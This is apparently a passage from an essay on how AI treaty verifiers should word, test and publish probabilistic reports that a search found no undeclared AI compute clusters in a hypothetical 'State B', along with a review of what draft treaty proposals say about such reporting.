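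> Inspectors cannot say whether State B has undeclared AI clusters until they have access to two military bases and the records of two grid operators. They have found no undeclared clusters so far.

The order matters because editors tend to cut from the end. The text that remains is incomplete but does not suggest that State B is innocent or guilty.

### A version for a head of government

A national intelligence service can state its prior, and a head of government will probably want one figure for all forbidden clusters. If the service started at 10%, split 2% and 8% between the larger and the smaller size, the clean search leaves 3.6%, and it could write:

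> We estimate about a 4% chance (between 2% and 6%) that State B has an AI cluster that it should have declared, and about a 96% chance that it does not. In standard intelligence terms, there is "almost no chance" of such a cluster. Before our search, we put the chance at 10%. Nearly all the remaining risk is of a cluster close to the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Our electricity specialists put the overall chance at 6%, because they think State B would generate its own power for such a cluster. We have low confidence in these figures because we have never tested our methods on a deliberately hidden cluster. Inspecting the two military bases that State B has closed would help most. If we found nothing there, our estimate would fall to about 2%. This estimate expires on March 31.

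This version leaves out the number of sites and most of the methods, which a head of government can ask for. It still mentions the bases because the reader can act on that information, for example by raising the matter with State B's leader.

The one-sentence public summary could be:

> After a year of searching, we put the chance that State B has an undeclared AI cluster above the legal limit at about 4%, down from 10%.

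This wording would be hard to shorten into a claim that State B has no hidden compute. Its disadvantage is diplomatic, since State B will learn that the service saw a 10% chance of hidden compute before the search. A government that wants to avoid this can publish only the 4% figure, but then the public can't tell how much the search changed the estimate.

### Tests to run before release

Writers are poor judges of whether their own report is clear, because they already know what it means. Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed even about what they had meant by "serious possibility". The verifier should therefore test the draft on people who did not work on it.

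The verifier tests the draft on ten people, who each read it for as long as the minister is likely to. It then takes the report away and asks them to write down the chance that State B has a cluster just over the limit, assuming they had put it at 10% before reading. The intended answer is about 4%, and the verifier uses wrong answers to work out what to fix.

| Answer | Likely misreading |
|---|---|
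| 0% | The reader took "we found none" to mean that there is none |
| 1% | The reader used the row for very large clusters |
| 40% or 60% | The reader confused the power of the search with the chance that a cluster exists |
| More than 10%, but well below 40% | The caveats made a clean search sound like bad news |

Ten readers are enough to expose a common misreading. If 30% of all readers would make a mistake, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will make it. Ten are too few to reliably expose rarer mistakes, since there is only about a 40% chance that any of them will make a mistake that 5% of readers would make.

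The inspectorate's version contains no residual probability, so its test needs a different question. The verifier could ask readers whether a government that accepts a 5% risk, and thought the risk was 10% before the search, should rely on the result. The right answer is no, because 10% is above the printed limit of 7%.

The verifier tests the headline by finding the smallest cluster it covers and looking up the chance that the search would have found a cluster of that size. "Inspectors would very likely have found any undeclared cluster in State B" fails because it covers clusters as small as 10,001 H100-equivalents, and the search had only about a 60% chance of finding one that size. "Inspectors would very likely have found a cluster of 100,000" passes because the chance is about 90%.

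A headline that omits cluster size covers far more than the verifier searched for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, roughly State B's limit. The same source puts the number above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. A headline about "AI clusters" of any size would therefore imply that analysts had sorted through this much larger group.

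**To test whether readers can tell a thorough search from a weak one**, the verifier writes a second report, in the same format, about an imaginary State D. Analysts there gave a hidden cluster a 4.8% chance, spent a month on a cursory review of satellite images and found nothing. The search had only a 10% chance of finding a cluster if one existed, so their estimate fell to 4.3%, the same as the final estimate for State B after a year of work.

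Readers who see both reports should be able to say which search was better. They can't if the reports contain only "about 4%, almost no chance". The test works better if State D's report sounds impressive, for instance because it mentions that analysts collected two million images. If readers then prefer State D's search, the verifier has overemphasized activity and should move the detection probability nearer the top of the report.

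### Repairing an over-hedged report

An anxious analyst might respond to all these tests by adding more warnings:

> We have so far found no indications of undeclared compute, but State B may have some, perhaps underground, underwater or abroad. We may not have interviewed everyone with relevant knowledge, and we cannot rule out concealment methods we do not know about.

Every statement here is true, but the paragraph would fail the test with State D because it would fit any search. Some readers may also conclude that the verifier suspects something, while others may skip the paragraph as routine self-protection.

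The verifier can first replace "may", "possibly" and "perhaps" with a single probability, since all three express the same doubt. It can then check whether each hiding place changes its estimate. It can cut "underwater" unless there is evidence for it, such as unusual marine construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* suggests that satellites would probably be good at tracking the building work but much worse at finding a finished site. "Abroad" belongs in the scope sentence, which already limits the search to the mainland.

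The warning about interviews is too vague to be useful, but there may be a real gap behind it. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of people who would know about undeclared compute, including AI researchers, data center staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments. If the verifier interviewed only data center staff, it can write, "We interviewed data center staff, but no chip suppliers or procurement officials." The minister can then ask for those interviews.

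The last warning, about unknown methods of concealment, can never disappear completely. It belongs in the detection probability, and repeating it in words makes readers count the same doubt twice. The repaired paragraph might read:

> Our search would have caught about six in ten clusters just over the limit, and it caught none. It would have been less likely to catch a cluster in an ordinary industrial building with its own power supply. We interviewed data center staff, but no chip suppliers or procurement officials.

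The verifier can also cut too much. If the verifier removed the sentence about power supplies, the remaining text would still be accurate, but a minister would not know which kind of cluster to worry about. The verifier can test each caveat by crossing it out and asking a reader whether the answer or the next step would change.

### What AI treaty proposals say about reporting

These model reports assume that someone has the authority to issue them and that someone else is entitled to read them. Proposals for AI agreements give more detail on how to search than on who may issue the reports or who may read them.

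Scher and colleagues go furthest, with a full draft treaty. Its two main bodies are a technical body, which collects declarations and coordinates inspections, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which decides how to respond. The draft also contains several reporting duties.

| What somebody reports | Who reports to whom | What the draft specifies |
|---|---|---|
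| Chip clusters | Each member to the technical body | Location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers |
| Results of inspecting a suspected site | Inspectors to the Executive Council | Only information pertinent to the agreement |
| Checks for banned research | The technical body to the Executive Council | As little sensitive information as possible |
| A cyber or military attack to stop banned AI work | The attacking state to the public | The purpose, the targets, the conditions for stopping and a promise to stop once they are met |
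| Certification that the banned work has stopped | The coalition of members, with no named recipient | No standard of proof |

The draft specifies precisely what a state must declare and what it must say when it attacks a data center. It does not appear to set any wording, probability or minimum cluster size for a report that inspectors found no hidden compute.

A negative finding could end a bombing campaign, as the last row of the table shows. Under the draft, members may use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, but they must stop if the coalition certifies that the work has ceased. The coalition might never certify anything if it insisted on certainty, and it might miss a hidden cluster if it accepted a weak search. Negotiators would need to decide in advance how large a residual probability of hidden compute they could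 accept.

Each inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. A report that "no inspection has found a violation in China" would mean little if China had vetoed every request. Printing the number of inspections requested beside the number carried out, as was done for State B's 33 sites, would remedy this. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country unless the Council agrees to change the limit. At that rate, the 31 visits in State B would take more than a year and a half.

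The United States and China would also each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give both everything it knew. They could still reach different answers because each would start from its own prior. The draft does not say how the coalition should report such a disagreement. A report like the inspectorate's would at least give both governments the same account of the search.

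Other members have weaker rights to information. The Executive Council may invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive material for those discussions. The head of the technical body may also publish details from its reviews of AI models, but only if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That condition would be very hard to meet for a routine finding about State B.

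When Baker and colleagues discuss how to report a result, they mainly consider declared chips. To protect secrets, they suggest that an automated compliance test could report as little as yes or no, and that the parties could allow it to reveal more if the result was unclear. This makes sense for checking whether a known computer ran an approved program. For a search of a whole country, a bare "yes, compliant" would have most of the faults of the press office's sentence.

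Baker and colleagues also suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area more closely, use more intrusive methods or, in an emergency, demand that the state switch off its declared clusters. Governments could also impose a partial penalty. The paper does not attach a probability to any of these steps. A hidden cluster could also keep running after the declared ones were switched off.

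*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) includes satellite and aerial surveillance, power monitoring, whistleblower protections and interviews, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. These measures are much like the search in State B, but the comparison of proposals does not cover reporting. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the system, what would trigger a response and how governments would settle disputes, which they call a separate line of research. Scher likewise describes the verifiers only by example, as perhaps a technical body with staff from certain member countries.

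This gap should be fairly easy to fill. Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that negotiators would write later. One annex could be a blank version of the State B report, with rows for each cluster size and spaces for refused sites, the main dissent and the expiry date. Governments would find it easier to agree on such a form before any of them knew which country it would be used to report on.
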